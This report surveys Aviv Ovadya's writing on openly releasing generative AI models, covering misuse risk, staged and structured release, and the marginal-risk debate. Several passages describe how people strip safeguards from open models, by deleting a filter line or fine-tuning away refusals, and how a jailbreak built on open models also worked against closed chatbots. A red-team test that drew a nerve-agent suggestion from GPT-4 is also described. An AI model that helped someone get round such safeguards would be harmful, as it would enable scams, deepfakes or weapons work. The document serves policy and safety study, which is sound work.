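# Aviv Ovadya on openly releasing powerful generative AI models

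## Ovadya's work and statements on releasing generative models

Aviv Ovadya researches technology governance and has written since 2019 about how developers should release generative models, the AI systems that produce text, images, audio or video. His work points towards degrees of release, with time beforehand to strengthen the institutions that a new model could damage. He does not accept a general rule that powerful models should be free for everyone to download, as some people in this debate want, or that they should stay with the companies that build them, as others prefer. Where a release could affect nearly everyone, he wants a representative group of the public to help decide, rather than leaving the decision to a chief executive alone.

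Ovadya's position is spread across academic papers, a magazine essay, a radio interview and a journal article, and no single text sets out all of it. He wrote some of these alone and others with one or two colleagues. The paper that deals most directly with open release has more than twenty authors, including Ovadya.

### Career

Ovadya earned bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science at MIT and worked in industry before focusing entirely on the effects of technology on society, according to DemocracyNext's profile *Aviv Ovadya*. He was chief technologist of the Center for Social Media Responsibility at the University of Michigan, and by 2019 he had founded the Thoughtful Technology Project, which his early papers about release list as his affiliation. He later served on the red team for GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in March 2023. A red team tries to make a system behave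 harmfully so that the developer can fix faults before release.

By then he was at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. He has also been an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the research group where Elizabeth Seger led two papers on openness that he co-authored. He founded the AI & Democracy Foundation and is its chief executive.

Some of these ties are relevant to assessing his views. He has advised Meta, Twitter and OpenAI, formally or informally, on public deliberation. The foundation also develops the kind of democratic process he recommends for decisions about AI, so he has both experience with that process and a professional stake in it.

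### Weights, open release and hosted access

A trained model consists of an architecture, which is the plan of the calculation, and weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) noted in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* that anyone who has only a published description of a model must train it again, which takes data, computing power and engineering skill. Someone who has the weights can run and modify the model without that work.

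Open release means making at least a model's architecture and weights free for anyone to download. It is also called open-weight release or, loosely, open-sourcing. Under structured access, the developer keeps the weights and lets people use or study the model through a controlled service. This is often an API, which lets other programs send requests and receive results. OpenAI offered GPT-4 this way, and Anthropic did the same with Claude 2.

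Every request to a hosted service reaches the developer's own computers, so the developer can filter requests, fix a fault for all users at once, or close an account. Leibowicz and colleagues illustrated this with a hypothetical case in which a government spy steals a reporter's password to a Google deepfake detection service and uses it to test whether a planned disinformation campaign would evade detection. Google notices the jump in traffic and locks the account. If Google had published the trained detector, the spy could have tested against a private copy for as long as necessary without anyone seeing the traffic.

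The same holds for a generative model. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that once the weights are released, users can get round the developer's safeguards. Those with enough skill and computing power can also fine-tune the model, training it further on new examples to add abilities that the developer never tested. If the developer finds a flaw and issues a corrected version, nobody has to install it, and people who exploit the flaw have good reason to keep the old one. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* makes the same point about recalling a flawed model and adds that thousands of model variants without safeguards already circulate.

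It makes little difference whether the developer meant to publish the weights. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to academic researchers and others case by case, to prevent misuse. About a week later someone leaked them, and they spread through a public file-sharing network. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) called the leak predictable and used it to warn against judging a release policy by its stated intent. Hosted access is therefore reversible only while the weights stay secure, and even then the developer cannot take back what users have already made with the model.

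Permanence also has benefits. A company can raise the price of a hosted service, change it or shut it down, but it cannot take a downloaded model away from a university laboratory or a small firm. Irreversibility alone does not determine whether a release is a mistake, but it does mean that the developer has to weigh the risks beforehand.

### The texts of 2019 to 2021

Ovadya's work on release began with synthetic media, meaning audio, video, images or text that software generates or manipulates, including deepfakes. By mid-2019, people were using face-swapping tools to harass journalists and synthetic voices to steal money, and machine-learning researchers were arguing about whether to hold back some of their results. That July, Ovadya and Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, published *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*. In it, they traced the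 path from a new capability to actual harm and listed many ways of releasing research. They said they were "not arguing for any specific approach" on when or how to distribute it.

That disclaimer rules out citing the paper as a case for closed models. Ovadya and Whittlestone did, however, reject the choice between "open" and "closed" as too crude. They recommended regular workshops on release, expert reviewers to take the burden of risk assessment off individual researchers, and trial systems for vetting people who ask for sensitive models. At the time, researchers often did that vetting with improvised web searches. The two also acknowledged that restriction can concentrate power in a few research groups and make the public think advances are more threatening than they are. They suggested that better procedures might even lead to more openness, because organisations were already withholding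 results on their own authority.

Later in 2019, Ovadya wrote a blunter essay on his own for MIT Technology Review, *Making deepfake tools doesn't have to be irresponsible. Here's how*. He addressed toolmakers, including those who write open-source systems for fun, and criticized their usual excuses. He called the claim that someone will build the technology anyway "not entirely false", but argued that how and when it arrives still matter and depend on people's choices. He wanted toolmakers to vet users, limit what a tool can produce, or build in protections such as watermarks. He also thought funders should refuse to support a tool whose makers do nothing to reduce misuse.

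The essay is the best evidence of Ovadya's own view at that time, and it is not hostile to open source. He thought that built-in protections would work best in hosted services but would still do some good in open tools, because many bad actors lack the skill to remove them. That argument has since weakened, at least for language models, because removing safeguards now takes minimal effort, according to the Centre for Future Generations. Ovadya also wanted funding for open-source software that makes such protections easy to add, and pointed to computer security, where free and simple tools have made many systems safer. In March 2020 he was due to repeat the essay's message to technology creators in a ten-minute conference talk, *Preventing Deepfake Tools from Being Used for Evil*.

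*The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, published in February 2021, is about detectors, not generators. A widely available detector helps journalists, but it also helps forgers, who can adjust a fake until it passes. Leibowicz and colleagues recommended "goldilocks exposure", a middle course in which a small number of trusted organisations get the strongest detectors and a wider circle gets weaker versions. They extended "similar concerns and approaches" to models that generate synthetic media, but only in a single sentence, which is too brief to support strong conclusions. The recommendation is a joint one, since the three authors contributed equally and drew on workshops with ten people from media, industry and civil society. The paper closes with the questions of who gets access, what sort of access they get, and how to choose them. The last of these became Ovadya's main subject.

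### The statements of 2023

By 2023 the argument had moved to language models and image generators. Stability AI had let anyone download its image generator Stable Diffusion, and its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, described this as democratising AI. In February Ovadya told the news site TechCrunch that it would be nice "to actually be using democratic processes", according to the Berkman Klein Center's list of his press comments. His complaint was about who had decided to release the model. It is unclear from the short extract whether he thought Stability AI should have kept it closed.

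GPT-4 came out the following month, and Ovadya drew on his experience on its red team to argue that red teaming was not enough. In a Twitter thread and an essay for WIRED, he proposed "violet teaming", which uses a new model to build defences for the institutions it may harm. He made his most direct statement on access in a radio interview at the end of March, *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says*, when Meghan McCarty Carino asked him who should control the technology. Ovadya described one group that would give everyone access, so that people could understand the technology and defend themselves against it, and another that trusted companies because they were at least trying to be responsible. He did not think either answer was "sufficient or ideal". He suggested asking a representative sample of the people the technology will affect, in his view nearly everyone on the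 planet, to decide what the limits should be and what developers should release. He also wanted as much protective work as possible to happen before release. The published interview is an edited transcript, but the views are clearly Ovadya's own.

The two papers that Seger led need more care.

*Democratising AI* distinguishes four meanings of the phrase: wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, wider sharing of the profits, and public influence over how it is governed. Seger and her four co-authors argued that public influence takes precedence, and that a public might legitimately choose to restrict access to some models. According to a note on the first page, Seger conceived most of the ideas and drafted most of the text, with feedback from Ovadya and others, while Ovadya conceived and drafted most of section 5.2. That section compares ways of making decisions about AI democratically,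 including through existing legislatures and regulators, bodies that bring together companies and civil society, and randomly selected panels of citizens. The passages on sharing models, including the one on LLaMA, are in another part of the paper, so they are best credited to the whole group, including Ovadya.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* favours restriction most strongly. A foundation model is one that people can adapt to many tasks, such as a large language model. The paper acknowledges that open-sourcing had until then brought substantial net benefits for most software and AI development. But it argues that some models likely to appear in the near future could pose such extreme risks, for instance by helping people make biological weapons, that developers should not open-source them, "at least not initially". It recommends rigorous risk assessment before any decision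 to release such a model, and government oversight when the stakes are high enough.

The paper addresses the question more directly than any other text with Ovadya's name on it, but it does not necessarily represent his own view. He is well down a list of more than twenty authors, and a note on the first page explains that authorship does not entail endorsement of every claim. His name shows that he was willing to be associated with the argument as a whole, but not that he would draw the line where the paper does or that he supports each of its recommendations to governments.

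In October, Ovadya (2023) discussed open models in *Reimagining Democracy for AI*, an article for the *Journal of Democracy* that proposed new democratic processes as a way between control by a few and unrestricted access for all. He wrote that nobody can "unrelease" an open system, so a single actor could affect the whole planet irreversibly. He also credited open systems with reducing corporate control and making research easier. He was guarded about a global ban on certain types of model, writing that "some argue" it might be necessary and describing how much disagreement there was. Announcing the article on the social network Bluesky, Ovadya (2023) gave "the public release of open AI models" as his example of an irreversible decision that crosses national borders. The article and the post support the claim that he regards open release as a matter for collective decision, but not the claim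 that he wants to prohibit it.

### Since 2023

Ovadya appears to have made no later statement devoted to open-weight models. The Berkman Klein Center's list of his publications and press comments runs to August 2025, and its 2024 and 2025 entries are about elections, social media feed design and democratic governance.

The closest later text is *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024), a November paper with fourteen authors, Ovadya first among them. It distinguishes its use of "democratic" from the common one, in which democratising AI simply means making it open and accessible. The paper names both the concentration of power and the spread of advanced capabilities to malicious actors as dangers. It lists the safety thresholds that a model must meet before release among the decisions that might plausibly belong to a democratic process, but only as an example, and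 calls its framework "intentionally agnostic" about which decisions the public should make. The main text does not discuss whether developers should publish weights.

Ovadya's public comments on open release date from the period of LLaMA and Stable Diffusion. Chinese models now dominate the open-weight field, according to the Centre for Future Generations, but he does not seem to have commented publicly on any of them.

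## How to judge whether a release will lead to harm

Ovadya's fullest method for judging the risk of a release is in the 2019 paper on synthetic media. In it, Ovadya and Whittlestone focused on deliberate misuse by malicious actors, which they called "mal-use". They asked what kind of hazard a piece of research creates and whom it helps. They then traced the steps a malicious actor would take from hearing about a capability to using it routinely.

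### Three kinds of hazard

A product hazard is software that someone can use to cause harm as it stands, such as a ready-made hacking kit. It helps people with little technical skill and people with weak motives, such as those who deceive others online for fun.

A data hazard is detailed information that a more capable person could use to make something harmful. Ovadya and Whittlestone's examples include trained models, training data and code. Data hazards help adversaries who have some technical ability but no first-rate researchers.

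Research creates an attention hazard when it draws attention to a harmful idea, such as using a cloned voice to make a phone scam more convincing. This helps adversaries who had not realised that the technology could be useful to them.

Under this scheme, openly released weights usually start as a data hazard. They become a product hazard once somebody builds an app around them that people can use without expertise, and anyone with the weights can build one. A developer who considers only the files it publishes will therefore underestimate how many people can use them.

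The remedies can also conflict. Researchers who say little to journalists about voice-cloning scams reduce the attention hazard, but public concern may persuade phone companies to make it harder for callers to fake their numbers.

### From capability to regular misuse

Ovadya and Whittlestone divided the path to harm into awareness, deployment and sustained use, and illustrated it with voice cloning. The technology is useful for translation and audio editing, but also for scams, political propaganda and market manipulation.

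Awareness means that malicious actors know about the capability and believe it will help them. A group that already spreads edited voice clips is more likely to notice a demonstration of voice cloning. A scammer who sees the technology's potential may still have to convince a superior that it justifies the cost, which is easier if some authority has vouched for it.

Deployment depends on how hard it is to turn the capability into a working tool. That depends on whether scammers need a machine-learning specialist, an ordinary programmer or nobody at all, and whether they can reproduce the system from the published paper, model and code. If a product requires the speaker's consent or adds a watermark, it also matters how easily scammers can get round these safeguards. A new tool helps them more if it fits what they already do. A phone-scam gang, for example, could add a cloned voice without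 changing the rest of its operation. Conditions outside the technology matter too. In the United States in 2019, a caller could easily make a call appear to come from a relative's number, which made a cloned voice more useful to a criminal.

Whether scammers keep using voice cloning depends on the return. If victims or banks can easily detect cloned voices, scammers may decide the risk is too high, or the police may soon stop them. Scammers can also misjudge the return and abandon a profitable method because they cannot measure what it earns.

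This breakdown shows how to reduce harm without withholding a model. A phone company that stops callers from faking their numbers makes voice cloning less valuable to scammers, regardless of who has the weights. The breakdown also helps explain why misuse can rise suddenly when the underlying technology has barely changed. Researchers had been able to generate fairly convincing faces for more than a year before websites let anyone do it instantly. People who ran fake accounts had often used photographs of real people, which a reverse image search could expose. Generated faces solved that problem and were easy to add to their existing work.

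Some harms do not follow this path. Ovadya and Whittlestone noted that the existence of synthetic video lets people dismiss real evidence as fake, even if nobody has misused a model. They also described a "disinformation ratchet", in which a group wins power through disinformation and then uses that power to spread more of it. They thought such indirect harms might matter more in the long run, but their three stages are little help in estimating them.

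### The access ratchet and the limits of restriction

A capability is much harder to deal with once it is easy to use and malicious actors have found it worth using. Ovadya and Whittlestone called this the access ratchet, because access to a technology generally widens and does not narrow again.

This was their answer to researchers who argue that a capability is unlikely to cause harm because nobody has misused it yet. Such a capability could be anywhere on the path. Their example was Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expressions in a video in real time. It had existed for three years, but nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product and its creators had not shared their code, which made misuse far less likely. But how long it would go without being misused depended on how much time or money someone would need to build such a product, and nobody could infer that from the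 lack of misuse so far.

Ovadya and Whittlestone conceded four difficulties with limiting access to prevent harm. The composition problem is that two pieces of research that each look harmless can become dangerous when combined. The slow drip problem is that research often advances in small steps, so it is hard to say which step is dangerous. The conflation problem arises when a field's legitimate goal is itself open to abuse. For example, software that holds a convincing conversation can support people or manipulate them on a large scale. The defector problem is that some groups may ignore an agreement to hold back and gain a competitive advantage over those who keep to it.

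They still thought restriction could help by slowing the spread of harmful tools, giving other people time to prepare. The length of that delay now depends largely on the defector problem. The best openly released models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). If that gap persists, a company that keeps its weights private may delay wide access to similar capabilities by only a few months, unless other developers hold back too. A few months is enough to fix some software flaws, but probably not to change a banking system or pass a law.

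### What open weights add to the risk

In the 2023 paper on highly capable models, which Ovadya co-signed, Seger and colleagues applied similar reasoning to weights. They looked at how easily people could misuse released copies, because a developer can't recall the weights or force anyone to update them.

Some safeguards are filters that run alongside a model, so anyone running a private copy can leave them out. Others come from training the model to refuse some requests, and further training can undo them. Either change costs far less than building a model. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest Llama 2 model, which Meta released in July 2023, cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train. Running it cost at most six cents for a 750-word prompt.

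They also explained why users have less reason to install safety updates for models than for ordinary software. A software update usually makes a program work better, and even then users of open-source software often fail to install it. A safety update to a model often removes one of the model's abilities, so even users with no harmful purpose may skip the update if they want that ability, and may keep quiet about the flaw.

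With ordinary software, publishing the code often helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers would probably have found many of the flaws anyway, while a patch usually fixes a flaw completely and automatic updates deliver it to users. Drawing on work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, Seger and colleagues argued that highly capable models are different. Researchers do not understand well how these models work internally, so they may be unable to find the source of a fault. Some remedies also require changes to social institutions, which take longer than a software patch. Seger and colleagues called this conclusion tentative because the balance between attackers and defenders varies with the model, its use and the parts that a developer releases.

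On this basis they concluded that developers should hold back the weights of certain future models, "at least initially". They were mainly concerned with extreme risks, meaning significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society. They thought the models of 2023 arguably did not yet pose such risks, but that it was prudent to assume the next generation might. They also thought developers might safely release such models later, once society had better defences and safety techniques had improved. As in the 2019 paper, restricting release is useful mostly because of what people do with the extra time.

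Metz (2023) reported in *The New York Times* that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety had used open models to develop a way round chatbots' safeguards. To the researchers' surprise, the method also worked on closed systems, including ChatGPT, Google Bard and Claude. Ovadya said in July 2023 that this showed "the brittleness of the defenses we are building into these systems".

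The finding supports both sides of the argument about open release. Access to open weights made it easier to attack closed models, so releasing a model can create risks beyond the model itself. But the finding also showed that closed models were less secure than their developers intended, which narrows the difference in risk between open and closed models. Ovadya's published comment was about the safeguards and did not address whether developers should release weights.

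### Objections about evidence

In March 2023, days after the LLaMA leak, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor questioned whether the expected harm was real. Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they noted that slightly less capable language models had been freely available for years, but they could find no documented case of malicious use apart from a research study. They doubted that such cases were going unreported, since the press had covered plenty of non-malicious misuse, such as students cheating and websites publishing error-filled articles.

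Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that cheaper text would do little to help disinformation campaigns or spammers. Producing false text was probably never the main cost of a disinformation campaign, and spammers struggle less with writing emails than with finding the few people who will fall for them. Narayanan and Kapoor took no position on whether developers should open-source language models, but they warned that companies with closed models have an interest in exaggerating the danger of open ones.

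*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this scepticism into a general test. It argued that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, the harm they add beyond what closed models and existing tools, such as web search, already make possible. To estimate this, an analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, then describes how common the harm already is and how society defends against it. The analyst next presents evidence of what open models add, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining assumptions.

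Kapoor and Bommasani's group applied this test to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete, including both that Ovadya co-wrote. They gave the 2019 discussion of voice cloning full marks for identifying the threat and stating its assumptions, but only partial marks for the other steps. The discussion made little comparison with closed models or other technology. They were harsher about the 2023 paper's cybersecurity passages, in which they found no evidence that open models had contributed to attacks. They added that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong.

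The criticism is stronger against the 2023 paper, because Seger and colleagues recommended restricting some releases, which requires judging how much harm those releases would add. Ovadya and Whittlestone were using voice cloning to illustrate a method. But Seger and colleagues were mainly concerned with future models, so they could not have had direct evidence of harm from them.

Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two risks and reached opposite conclusions. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Such images had existed for years, and one bot on the messaging service Telegram had already produced more than 100,000 of them. But people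 could adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, then share it with others who could run it on a laptop without technical skill. Kapoor and colleagues found clear harm from real cases and thought it was already too late to stop the models from spreading.

The 2019 method partly answers the argument from missing evidence. Its stages explain why a capability might be available for years without much misuse, and what could change that, such as a simpler product or a new way to profit. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about spam fits the method well because it is a claim about low returns. But they disagreed with Ovadya and Whittlestone about future risk. Narayanan and Kapoor treated a lack of reported misuse as a reason to lower estimates of that risk, while Ovadya and Whittlestone thought it revealed little without an explanation of what was limiting misuse.

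The method does not weight its factors or produce a probability, and it does not specify how long a release must go without evidence of harm before concern should fall. Someone who favours restriction could therefore use it to explain away any lack of such evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor were more exact, saying that people should rethink the risk if a few more months passed after the LLaMA leak without reports of malicious use. The method also does not compare open models with closed ones, which a decision about open release requires.

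Misuse of open models is also harder to observe. As Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, developers cannot see what people do with downloaded weights or trace abuse to its source. The framework is a joint project of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models. Victims and police may still notice the harm, but they will often be unable to tell which model was involved.

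### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Documented misuse of generative models is no longer rare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with advisers from more than thirty countries, found ample documentation of people using AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without consent, but systematic data on how common and how severe these harms are remain limited.

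Voice cloning has therefore followed the path that Ovadya and Whittlestone described, although criminals had already begun to use synthetic voices by the time the pair wrote. Seger and colleagues cited a report that scammers had used an executive's cloned voice to steal $35 million from a Japanese company. The fraud can be very lucrative, but such cases do not show how often it succeeds or whether the criminals used open models. The evidence against open release is stronger for sexual deepfakes, because investigators have linked many of the images to open models.

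There are also signs of activity at the deployment stage. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports that people have adapted numerous open models specifically to perform harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that sellers on underground markets now offer ready-made AI tools that reduce the skill needed for cyberattacks. In Ovadya and Whittlestone's terms, these are product hazards. Kapoor and colleagues' low 2024 estimate for one kind of cyber risk needs revisiting, although the newer evidence does not separate the effects of open and closed models.

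Biological weapons are the extreme case, and the best public experiment found that access to language models had little effect. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

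The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%), and the difference was not significant. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through the steps. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have slightly hindered participants or helped them substantially. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

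These models do very well on written biology tests, so the trial supports Ovadya and Whittlestone's view that a capability is only one part of the path to harm. It also supports the demand for a comparison with existing tools, because without the internet-only group, researchers might have credited the models with what people could learn from videos. All the models were closed, but they ran without safety classifiers, so the result is relevant to open models, whose users can remove such protections.

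The trial does not show that openly releasing today's most capable models is safe. So few people finished the core tasks that it could easily have missed a moderate effect. It tested novices, whereas a data hazard mainly helps people who already have some skill. The models it used date from mid-2025 and are now well behind the best. Bengio and colleagues reported that during 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

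Seger and Kapoor were in the writing group for the 2026 safety report, which draws on both their approaches to open weights. Bengio and colleagues shared Seger's concerns that a release can't be undone and that safeguards can be removed, but thought that for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits may outweigh the added risk. They wrote that to avoid catastrophic harm, developers should test a model before release and account for the possibility that someone will retrain it for harmful purposes. OpenAI did this for the open models it released in August 2025, and reported that even the versions it had deliberately made harmful did not reach its threshold for high capability.

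Bengio and colleagues presented marginal risk as one way to evaluate a release, but noted that each new model may add only a little to the risk from those already available, so every release can look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing. If ten releases in a row each raised the risk by 5%, the total would rise by about 63%. This problem is close to the concern behind the access ratchet, and it gives Ovadya's side a better answer to the marginal-risk argument than the 2019 paper did. To account for the cumulative increase, a developer would need to compare a new model with some fixed earlier point as well as with its latest competitors.

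Researchers have not settled how much risk open models add compared with closed ones, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). There is more agreement that some models could be dangerous to release openly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that some models might enable acute misuse if developers released their weights, even with safeguards.

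Tse and colleagues concluded that developers should set lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones, because they lose control of open models after release. They also observed that running and adapting the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so for now the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced groups. Seger and colleagues had expected this barrier to weaken as computing became cheaper and training methods improved. A developer assessing such a model therefore has to consider who could misuse it in a few years as well as at release.

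## What to release, when, to whom and with what safeguards

A developer that thinks a model is too risky to publish in full can still release part of it, release it later, or give it to fewer people. In 2019 Ovadya and Whittlestone grouped these choices into what to release, when, and to whom. They borrowed from fields that already handle dangerous knowledge. Computer-security researchers often hold back details of a flaw until the software's maker has had a chance to fix it. Biology laboratories sort microorganisms by safety level, from level 1, which allows work on an open bench, to level 4, which requires airlocks and special clothing.

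### The 2019 menu

The least a developer can publish is a paper describing the idea, in more or less detail. The developer can also release training data, source code, a trained model, a system that other people can modify, or a finished system that anyone can run. Most of these can be limited to some degree. For instance, a released model can be weaker than the developer's best or harder to fine-tune. Researchers can also choose whether to describe harmful uses.

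The developer can release its work immediately, or on a set date to leave time to prepare defences. It can hold the work back and review the risk at intervals, such as every two months. It can wait for an outside event, such as another group publishing the same technique. Or it can use staged release, releasing increasingly powerful versions on a timetable or as events allow.

A public release can come with a lot of publicity or very little. To limit the audience, a developer can consider requests one by one, perhaps setting conditions on use. Under a system of safety levels, people or organisations would pass an audit once and then have access to everything at their level. Research groups can form trusted communities that share material among themselves.

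Ovadya and Whittlestone said that the field would also need guidelines for choosing among these options, a process for applying those guidelines and somebody to run it, but they worked out only the options. A developer can still use their list to find alternatives it had overlooked.

The best-known staged release was already under way when they wrote. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only the smallest version, citing the risk of misuse. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had found no strong evidence of misuse. By then two computer scientists from Brown University had trained and published a model of the same size. The staged release gave researchers nine months to study the smaller versions, but OpenAI did not control when a model of the full size became public.

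### Two plans for a voice-cloning model

Suppose a laboratory has built a model that can copy anyone's voice from a minute of speech. The laboratory and both plans below are hypothetical.

| | Open plan | Gradual plan |
|---|---|---|
| What | Paper, code and weights, with a watermark on by default | Paper without full training details, and a hosted service |
| When | Everything on one day | Banks and makers of detection tools first, customers three months later, and a review every two months of whether to publish the weights |
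| To whom | Anyone | Vetted customers, plus a few approved universities that may download the weights |

Under the open plan, someone who is losing their speech to illness can keep a copy of their own voice on a laptop, and no company can withdraw it. Programmers can adapt the model to a language with too few speakers to interest a business. But the laboratory cannot cut off a scammer's access, and the banks get no warning.

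The gradual plan gives the banks three months, and the laboratory can close the account of anyone who clones a stranger's voice. But the patient has to pay whatever the laboratory charges and trust it with recordings. Researchers it turns down cannot check its safety claims. A university could also leak the weights, and criminals would then have them while most honest users still had only the hosted service.

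The gradual plan protects very little if a similar model is already free to download. If there is none and the banks would really use the three months to change how they confirm a customer's identity, the delay could be worthwhile. A laboratory that picks the gradual plan without asking the banks restricts access for no clear benefit.

### Safeguards inside the tool

The 2019 paper also covers protections that developers can build into synthetic media tools, and Ovadya expanded on them in his essay for MIT Technology Review. He began with the strongest. A company can vet its users or limit what its tool can make. The video company Synthesia worked only with business clients it had vetted. Another company, Humen, offered only a fixed set of movements for the person in a generated video, and a voice tool could offer only preselected voices.

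Those limits do not suit a general tool meant for wide use. For such tools, the MIT Technology Review essay has a list of further measures:

- a visible or audible notice that the result is synthetic, or at least a record of this in the file's metadata;
- consent from the person imitated, which the voice-cloning company Lyrebird checked by making users speak particular phrases;
- output that is not unduly hard to detect, and cooperation with the people who build detectors;
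- hidden watermarks, some that anyone with the right tool can read and others that are secret and hard to remove;
- logs that let researchers and journalists check whether a particular tool probably made a given video;
- terms of use that penalise people for removing watermarks or ignoring consent.

Ovadya called none of these perfect or sufficient alone and wanted developers to combine them.

Ovadya claims that these protections still do some good because many bad actors lack the skill to remove them. For open weights, whether that is true depends on where each protection sits. Vetting, logs and enforceable terms are of little use once people run private copies. Users can leave out a consent check, a spoken notice, or a watermark that a separate program adds to the finished file as easily as they can a filter. In their 2023 paper on open-sourcing, Seger and colleagues reported that users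 could remove the safety filter from the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting one line of code.

Fine-tuning takes more skill, about the level of a graduate course in machine learning according to Seger and colleagues. But only one person needs that skill, because once somebody publishes a version without the protections, everyone else can download it. In his argument, Ovadya considers each bad actor separately and leaves out this kind of sharing.

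The claim is partly right, because built-in protections still work on people who use the official version and do not look for another, which probably includes many who misuse a tool on impulse. They also label the work of honest users, so journalists have fewer unmarked synthetic files to assess. They would hardly hinder an organised phone-scam gang. Ovadya seems aware of this weakness, having called for research into whether developers can build detectability into a trained model before they distribute it. Such a watermark would be part of the weights, so deleting a line of code would not remove it, though further training might.

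### When restriction fails

Withholding a technology may not stop other people from getting it. In *Democratising AI*, Seger and colleagues give the example of DreamBooth, a technique for teaching an image generator to reproduce a particular subject from a few pictures. Google researchers published a paper on it in 2022 but withheld the code because "malicious parties might try to use such images to mislead viewers". One person reproduced the technique for Stable Diffusion in 11 days and released the result as open source.

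The second example is the LLaMA leak. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* traced the spread to a link on the message board 4chan. A Meta spokesperson defended sharing the weights only with approved researchers, saying the policy allowed the company to "balance responsibility and openness". Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the model was now "in the worst place of all", still relatively closed to the public but available to every malicious actor who looked for it.

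The restrictions failed for different reasons. Google held back the code, but the paper explained the method well enough for a skilled reader to rebuild it, and Stable Diffusion was already available to run it on. Meta limited who could have the weights, but relied on every recipient to keep them private.

Seger and colleagues thought both cases called for "realism" about what a release policy will achieve. A developer has to ask how quickly an outsider could rebuild what it is withholding, and what happens if one recipient breaks the rules. Neither failure implies that developers should publish everything. An outsider could copy DreamBooth cheaply because Stability AI had already paid to train the underlying model. A large model that nobody has released costs millions of dollars to reproduce, so withholding its weights can delay outsiders by more than 11 days. But a developer that sends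 those weights to hundreds of laboratories should plan as if they will become public.

### Structured access

In their 2023 paper on open-sourcing, Seger and colleagues ask whether developers can provide the main benefits of openness without releasing the weights. They start from people's reasons for wanting the weights. Some want to check a model for faults, some to build on it, and some to stop a few companies from controlling the technology.

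To check for problems before releasing a model openly, they suggested offering successively larger versions through a hosted service and watching what people do with each. If the developer has to add many safety measures between versions, that strongly suggests an open release would lead to misuse, since users could remove those measures. If few problems appear, the developer can publish the weights with more confidence. However, users wait longer for the benefits, and competitors who skip the process can take the market.

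Outside auditors can do much of their work by sending requests to a hosted model. Those who need to fine-tune it could use a research API, a version of the service with broader permissions for trusted researchers. The developer could then inspect the training data they submit, which it cannot do with a downloaded copy. The alternative is gated download, which gives approved people the weights themselves. This allows them more freedom, but the weights could leak, as LLaMA's did.

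Developers can also pay members of the public to report faults. OpenAI tried this with ChatGPT, offering $20,000 in API credits, and received more than 1,500 submissions. The submissions revealed few problems that OpenAI's own testers had missed, but they showed the company which attacks people try most often.

Hosted access is poorly suited to some research. Scientists who study a model's internal workings need to change its weights directly, which takes full or nearly full access. In 2023, Seger and colleagues thought this was not yet a serious drawback, because the methods were too immature for the largest models. They were more worried that a developer could choose friendly auditors or shut out critics. They suggested that governments consider making audits mandatory, and that a body representing several interests decide which researchers get access.

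A technology can also benefit people who never use it. In *Democratising AI*, Seger and colleagues gave the example of an AI drug-discovery tool. Few people besides pharmaceutical researchers would gain much from using it, and someone could repurpose it to find new poisons. A small group could run the tool under controls while everyone had access to the medicines. This argument for restricting access is weaker for language models, which hundreds of millions of people use directly and which programmers adapt in ways the developer would not have thought of.

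### Early access for defenders

Ovadya had privileged access of this kind himself. According to the Financial Times (2023), OpenAI hired about 50 academics and experts to test GPT-4 over six months. One of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, got the model to suggest a new nerve agent and then, with added tools, to find somewhere to make it. Findings like this let a developer train the model to refuse such requests before launch.

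Ovadya came to think that red teaming was necessary but not enough. He told McCarty Carino that traditional red teaming is mostly meant to protect the system itself, whereas GPT-4 could affect public institutions and trust across society. A model might pass its tests and still create problems that banks, courts or newspapers could not handle. And even if GPT-4 refuses a request, another company's model might not.

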